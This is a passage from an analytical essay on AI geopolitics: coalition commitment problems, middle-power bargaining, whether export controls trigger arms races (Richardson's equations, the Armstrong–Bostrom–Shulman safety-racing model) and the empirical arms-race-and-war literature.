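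The coalition could drop the political conditions and ask only for safety rules, as Chips for Peace would allow. Otherwise it would have to become so strong that China's leaders would be worse off refusing its terms than accepting them, and they would have strong reason to resist before then.

The United States, the coalition's leading member, may not agree to the plan either. KPBS reports that President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

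### The commitment problem

An outsider might like the offer and still refuse it, because it cannot be sure that the bloc will keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a bloc offers an excluded state a share of AI's benefits if it gives up its own advanced programme. The state has three options, with these invented payoffs:

- **Join.** It gets 50 if the bloc keeps its promise. If the bloc breaks it, the state gets 10, because it no longer has a programme to fall back on.
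- **Race.** It gets 60 if it catches up. If it falls behind it gets 20, the value of the poorer offer that the bloc would make at that point.
- **Strike first.** It has an even chance of disabling the bloc's leading project. Success is worth 60 because the contest becomes equal again, and failure costs it 10 because the bloc retaliates.

If the bloc keeps its promise with probability *p*, joining is worth 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 40*p*. The state's best choice depends on *p* and on its prospects in the race.

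| Chance the bloc keeps its promise | Chance of catching up | Join | Race | Strike first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 42 | 30 | 25 | Join |
| 30% | 25% | 22 | 30 | 25 | Race |
| 30% | None | 22 | 20 | 25 | Strike first |

The bloc offers 50 now and 20 later, so a state that trusts it should accept early. But the bloc has less reason to keep paying once the state has closed its programme. The bloc's leaders may be sincere but unable to bind their successors. The United States abandoned Roosevelt's 1944 promise of atomic cooperation with Britain within two years. The American reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip gave Chinese officials a similar reason for doubt.

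In the last row, the state strikes because it can neither catch up nor trust the bloc. The entente aims for a lead that no rival can overtake. If it gains that lead without doing anything to build trust, it could move an outsider from the second row to the third. The result depends heavily on how much the state would lose if its attack failed. If failure meant a war with a loss of 100 for the state, striking would be worth −20 and the state would reluctantly join. Nuclear-armed rivals might therefore hold back, although a government that joins only out of fear has good reason to cheat.

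Making the promise more believable would help. In the third row, the state would join if it thought the bloc had more than a 37.5 percent chance of keeping its word. The bloc could also let the state keep something of value. If a broken promise left the state with 30 instead of 10, joining in the second row would be worth 36, which is better than racing.

Measures that protect an outsider also make it easier for the outsider to cheat. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the coalition and keep the chips and models it had received. Giving the state only online access would prevent this, but the coalition could then cut it off suddenly. O'Keefe mentions a possible compromise that he calls speculative, which is to supply chips with built-in mechanisms that block certain dangerous uses. Buyers might suspect that these mechanisms could also switch their chips off.

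The two sides could exchange benefits and restraint in small instalments, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. This would work best while AI advanced gradually. If one side could suddenly pull far ahead, it might gain more by breaking the agreement at that moment than it expected to gain from all the later instalments.

### Wider membership

Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed group cannot manage dangers that cross its borders. Its inspectors would have no access to some of the riskiest places, and countries that had not helped write the rules would have little reason to obey them. He notes that Amodei's June plan mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although their weaker health systems and cyber defences leave many of them among the most exposed.

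He wants the UN General Assembly to start developing ways to verify compliance, and he wants the most exposed states to have a central part in setting standards. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

Ryan admits that verification is hard and proposes starting early. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations. A harder problem is that such a body could not restrict American or Chinese models without those governments' consent. Open membership also removes one of a coalition's incentives for compliance, because states receive the benefits whether or not they comply.

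Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed safely, while keeping today's safe uses of AI available. The two countries would verify each other's compliance because they do not trust each other.

This would avoid leaving a superpower outside with the means to race or strike. Other countries would also have to give up advanced AI development, but they could not complain that the leaders had kept it for themselves. The main difficulty would be getting started, because both governments would have to believe that superintelligence threatened them more than the other country did. Trump's response to a much milder slowdown suggests that the American government is far from that view.

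### Middle powers

The Korea Times discusses how countries that want neither the United States nor China to write the rules could pool their resources. The main obstacle is their limited computing capacity. By the newspaper's figures, the EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and all other countries outside the United States and China have roughly 5 percent combined. If they pooled all of it, they would have two-thirds as much as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. The narrower pool that Sergey Lagodinsky proposed for the EU and four partners would be smaller still.

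A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which American AI companies cannot easily replace. But the US government might not believe the threat, because South Korea and most of the Netherlands' neighbours rely on American military protection and their companies use American technology.

A middle-power coalition might do better to bargain for guaranteed access to American models. If its members agreed to respond together whenever the United States cut one of them off, the United States would lose more by breaking its promise of access, which would make the promise more credible. Each member would have to risk its own access for the others, but during the Anthropic shutdown in June 2026, Britain asked for an exemption for itself.

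## Whether exclusion leads to arms races

Critics often warn that export controls and closed coalitions will start an arms race. Max Tegmark, for example, predicts that the entente would make China race. The warning combines the claim that exclusion makes both the bloc and the outsider build up faster than they otherwise would with the claim that a faster build-up makes war, or a disastrous accident, more likely. Political scientists have tested the link between arms races and war for decades, but they have done little to test whether exclusion leads to arms races.

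### The tests for an arms race

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals in response to each other. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) proposed strict tests for one, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied to AI. The rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. They must also increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25.

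Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably pass the tests of comparable capabilities and connected policies but clearly fail the spending test. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research in the US defence budget for 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the total. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 percent. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at about 1 percent of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that use the technology best gain the advantage.

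Scharre still sees risks in the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. Armed forces may hand more decisions to machines because their rivals' machines react faster, until commanders can no longer control the fighting. They may also skimp on testing. Schedule pressure led the developers of the American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The United States was not racing anyone to build such an aircraft, so an armed force can evidently cut corners without an arms race.

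One objection to Scharre's argument is that the 10 percent threshold is a convention. Scharre notes that other researchers use different thresholds and some use none, although most look for unusually rapid growth. Another objection is that private companies make most of the investment in AI, so defence budgets leave out much of the capability that would matter in a war. Scharre replies that most private AI investment does not go into weapons. That is true, but a government could take over a commercial data centre in a crisis, and its rivals know this. The spending test could therefore miss a build-up, though that possibility is not evidence that one is under way.

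### Military budgets in 2025 and 2026

There was still no arms race in 2025 by Wallace's measure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that US military spending fell by 7.5 percent that year, to $954 billion, while China's rose by 7.4 percent, to $336 billion. The Chinese government proposed a 7 percent increase in its official defence budget for 2026, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*.

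The Trump administration then asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defense in the 2027 fiscal year, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The budget of one small office that tests autonomous weapons would have grown from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. The request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 3 percent of the total and nine times the AI research spending that Bloomberg Government counted in 2020, though that comparison sets computing infrastructure against research.

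Congress has not provided most of this money. The administration wanted to pass $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. In early December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that a large reconciliation bill for defence was probably not feasible, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*. He said the administration still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by other means.

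If it succeeds, the United States will easily pass the 10 percent threshold. But Wallace's definition requires two rivals to speed up together, and China has not sped up. Also, much of the American increase would pay for things that have little to do with Chinese AI, such as missile interceptors, munitions and shipyards.

Part of the request does look like a response to exclusion. In its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requests $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including $18 billion to fill the national stockpile and $24.3 billion to expand production of rare earths and other minerals. The department wants to rely less on foreign markets and relieve shortages that affect weapons. China's mineral controls probably made the sum larger. Most of the money would go to mines, refineries and stockpiles. This is independent capability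 building, but a test based on total military spending would count it as arming.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also reject the race label, but for a different reason: they see no finish line in AI. A country that got ahead could win permanently only by using its lead to conquer or disable its rival, which few advocates of "winning" openly propose.

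Arbel and Tokson, like ChinaTalk, argue that a leader's progress helps its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed little about how it worked, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept, however, that leads in hardware, such as chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades.

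The main worry is that politicians who talk about a race may bring one about. If each government treats its rival's investment as proof of hostile intent, each will invest more, and the other will take that as further proof. Exclusion could strengthen this effect, especially when officials justify it as Jake Sullivan did in 2022, by saying that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Chinese officials could cite that statement to argue for a bigger budget.

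Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could still provoke a race that would not otherwise happen. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that it might lead to war, and that developers in a hurry might lose control of their AI. War could start by miscalculation because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might think it was stronger. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

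Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars not fought directly between great powers are also likely to speed up military AI competition, because armies use them to test new systems and then share what they learn. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. There were 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in any year since records began in 1946.

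Kempkey and colleagues reached these conclusions by judging historical cases and earlier research, and they estimate the direction of the effect but not its size. Exclusion may contribute to competition in military AI, since sanctions give Russia, Iran and North Korea a reason to trade with one another. But the wars would encourage this competition even if nobody had formed a technology bloc.

### Richardson's equations

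The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who studied the causes of war, described an arms race with two equations. For a bloc and an outsider, they are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *x* is the bloc's effort and *y* is the outsider's, such as what each spends on military AI. The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two efforts change. Three things determine each rate:

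- **Reaction** (*a* and *b*) is how strongly each side responds to the other's effort.
- **Cost** (*m* and *n*) is how strongly the burden of its own effort holds each side back.
- **Grievance** (*g* and *h*) is the push to arm that each side would feel even if the other made no effort at all.

If *mn* is greater than *ab*, costs outweigh reactions and the build-up settles at a steady level. If *ab* is greater, each response provokes a larger one and, as long as there is some grievance, both efforts grow without limit. The steady levels are those at which neither effort is changing:

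*x* = (*ng* + *ah*)/(*mn* − *ab*) and *y* = (*mh* + *bg*)/(*mn* − *ab*)

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a technology bloc. Suppose that *a* and *b* are 0.5 and everything else is 1. Both sides then settle at an effort of 2, where the outsider's reaction to the bloc raises its effort by 1, its grievance raises it by another 1, and cost lowers it by 2.

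| What exclusion does | *h* | *n* | Bloc's effort | Outsider's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no exclusion) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubles the outsider's grievance | 2 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Doubles its grievance and raises its costs | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises its costs only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When exclusion doubles the outsider's grievance, the outsider starts to build up at once. The bloc has no new grievance, but it reacts to the buildup and ends up making a third more effort than before. In this case, the bloc's restrictions have left it facing a stronger rival.

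But exclusion also makes it more expensive for the outsider to build up, because it has to smuggle what it needs or make it at home. If *n* rises to 1.5, both sides' efforts return to 2. Exclusion then has two large effects that cancel out, so neither is visible in the effort levels alone. Denial holds the pressure down only while it keeps costs high. If the outsider finds a new supplier or learns to make the goods itself, *n* falls back to 1, the grievance remains, and both sides' efforts climb to the levels in the second row. Huawei's growing output of AI chips is a step in that direction, although it still falls far short of replacing what China has lost.

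Defenders of export controls hope for something like the last row, where the outsider's costs rise but its grievance does not. This is most likely if the outsider already resents the bloc so much that another restriction hardly adds to its resentment.

Exclusion could also make the outsider react more strongly to what the bloc does, which may be the worst result. If *b* doubled to 1 and everything else stayed at its starting value, the efforts would settle at 3 and 4, higher than when grievance doubled. If *b* reached 2, *ab* would equal *mn*, and the efforts would never settle.

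The two sides in Richardson's model react mechanically, without planning ahead, negotiating or bluffing, and their grievances never fade. The equations are therefore poor for forecasting, but they make clear that anyone who predicts an arms race has to show that exclusion adds more to grievance and reaction than to cost.

### When the racers economise on safety

In Richardson's equations, the drawback of racing is the effort it takes. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different drawback, reduced safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care.

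Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's care. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins safely when enmity is 0, and a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster when it is 1.

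Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A little more care benefits a team only if it wins, which with *k* equal teams happens one time in *k*. It also makes the team slightly more likely to lose to a rival, and that matters more when enmity is high. These two considerations balance when

*s* = μ/(*ke*)

up to a maximum of 1. Care therefore falls if there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because when teams differ widely in capability, cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

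A bloc can change both the number of teams and their enmity. Suppose there are two allied teams and one outsider, with μ equal to 1 and enmity of 0.5 (again, illustrative numbers), and the allies merge.

| Teams | Enmity | Care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Two, after the merger | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Two, after the merger | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Two, after the merger | 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% |

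If enmity stays the same, the merger removes the danger, since a fully careful team in this model never causes a disaster. If enmity rises by half, to 0.75, the benefit disappears, and if it rises further, the merger increases the danger. When there are more teams, a smaller rise in enmity cancels the benefit. A merger that reduced five teams to four would stop helping once enmity had risen by a quarter. The model does not predict how much enmity a bloc would cause, so the overall effect of forming one is uncertain.

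Pax Silica may deepen Chinese hostility without the benefit of merging any AI developers, and the leading American companies still compete with one another. Dario Amodei's proposal that companies in democracies agree on limits would come closer to a merger, because companies that had agreed on safety measures would have less reason to cut them to get ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows how capable every team is, the leader's level of care can be no higher than its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it were any higher, the runner-up could overtake the leader by being less careful, and would prefer to do so. With enmity of 0.75, a lead of 0.6 allows a care level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.15 allows 0.2. If two teams know they are equally capable, neither takes any care.

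This gives some support to Amodei's argument that denying chips to authoritarian states would create a "buffer" for safety. If controls doubled the bloc's lead from 0.15 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's care would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, because the lead grew proportionally more than the enmity. But the benefit depends on how long the lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, while the chip controls were in force. In the model, the leader also always uses its lead to take more care, but a real company might use it to release products sooner.

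The finding about information is compatible with the fear of Rendall and colleagues that uncertainty could lead to war, because the two concern different dangers. A developer has reason to hurry if it knows that its rival is close behind, and a government may start a war it cannot win if it does not know how strong its rival is. A bloc could reduce both dangers by telling outsiders about its safety measures and military intentions, but not about how close its next model is to completion.

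The model depends on the assumption that the first powerful AI decides everything. If Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, a team that comes second can try again, so it has less reason to take safety risks. But a company that believes the first superintelligence will settle the future may cut corners even if it is wrong.

### Arms races and war

Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers to find out whether arms races lead to war. For each dispute, he took each side's rate of growth in military spending, smoothed out the yearly jumps, and multiplied the two rates together. The result was meant to be high only if both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

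Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, disputed both the index and the way Wallace had counted wars. Because the index multiplies the two states' rates of increase in military spending, a build-up by one side can score as high as a race. If one state increases its spending by 30 percent a year and its rival by 3 percent, the product is 90, almost the same as if both had increased their spending by 9.5 percent. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of enemies. He counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, for example, as a new case of a dispute turning into war, although the Second World War had been going on for years. When Diehl recoded the cases, the difference in how often disputes with and without arms races turned into war was small enough to be due to chance.

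In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
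|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's percentages are much closer to Diehl's than to Wallace's. Her result is more convincing than Diehl's mainly because she had three times as many disputes. If arms races and war were unrelated, about six of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race would have become wars, but 14 did. Wallace was right that there is a link but greatly overstated it. In Sample's data, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

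All three studies start from disputes, which biases them against the idea that arming keeps the peace. If two states armed so heavily that neither dared to start a dispute, they would not appear in the data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by first listing arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and go to war, and found no sign that arms races deterred either.

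Gibler and colleagues compared rivals only with other rivals, which also partly answered a more basic objection, that hostile states both arm and fight because they are hostile. The answer is only partial because some rivals are more hostile than others, and a government that expects a war next year will arm for it now. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already urged researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might cause a war directly if one side attacked before its rival could catch up, or indirectly by bringing hardliners to power. The link would be spurious if a quarrel over territory caused both the arming and the war, in which case stopping the arms race alone would not prevent the war.

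These explanations are hard to separate statistically, and Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached a stalemate. He objects that rivalry is too crude a substitute for motive, because knowing that two states are rivals does not explain why their build-ups turn into a race. The studies are good evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war, but weaker evidence that they cause it. They also draw on two centuries of data on armies and battleships, which governments could count far more easily than AI capabilities.

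### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the effect of exclusion. Gibler and colleagues, for example, study what followed arms races, not whether one rival had earlier denied the other a technology. Research on the causes of arms races comes closer. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, Salient Stakes, and the Causes of Conventional Arms Races*, explains them by uncertainty and by how much the rivals have at stake. He argues that feeling threatened is not a sufficient explanation, because arms races are so costly that states should prefer to settle their disagreements first. Exclusion could plausibly increase both uncertainty and the stakes, by pushing the outsider to develop technology in secret, which would leave the bloc less sure of the outsider's strength, and by marking the technology as worth fighting over. That is an inference from Rider's theory, and he did not test it.

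The chip controls of October 2022 had no visible effect on the growth of China's official defence budget, which is a rough measure of whether they set off an arms race of the kind Wallace described. In such a race, Chinese military spending should have accelerated soon after the controls. According to China Daily, the official budget has grown by less than 10 percent every year since 2016, and the 7 percent increase for 2026 is the smallest since 2021.

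This is weak evidence. The official budget leaves out a good deal of spending, since SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is about a fifth higher than the official figure for 2026. Much of China's response to the controls has also gone through companies such as Huawei, whose spending does not appear in a defence budget. Even complete figures would not show whether exclusion drives military spending, because under Richardson's equations spending can stay steady either if exclusion has no effect or if it causes a strong grievance whose effect on spending is offset by high costs.

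A proper test would compare military spending across many pairs of equally hostile rivals, where one side had cut off the other's access to a strategic technology in only some of the pairs. The firm-level studies could make this kind of comparison because they had data on thousands of firms, but there have been only a handful of technology blocs.
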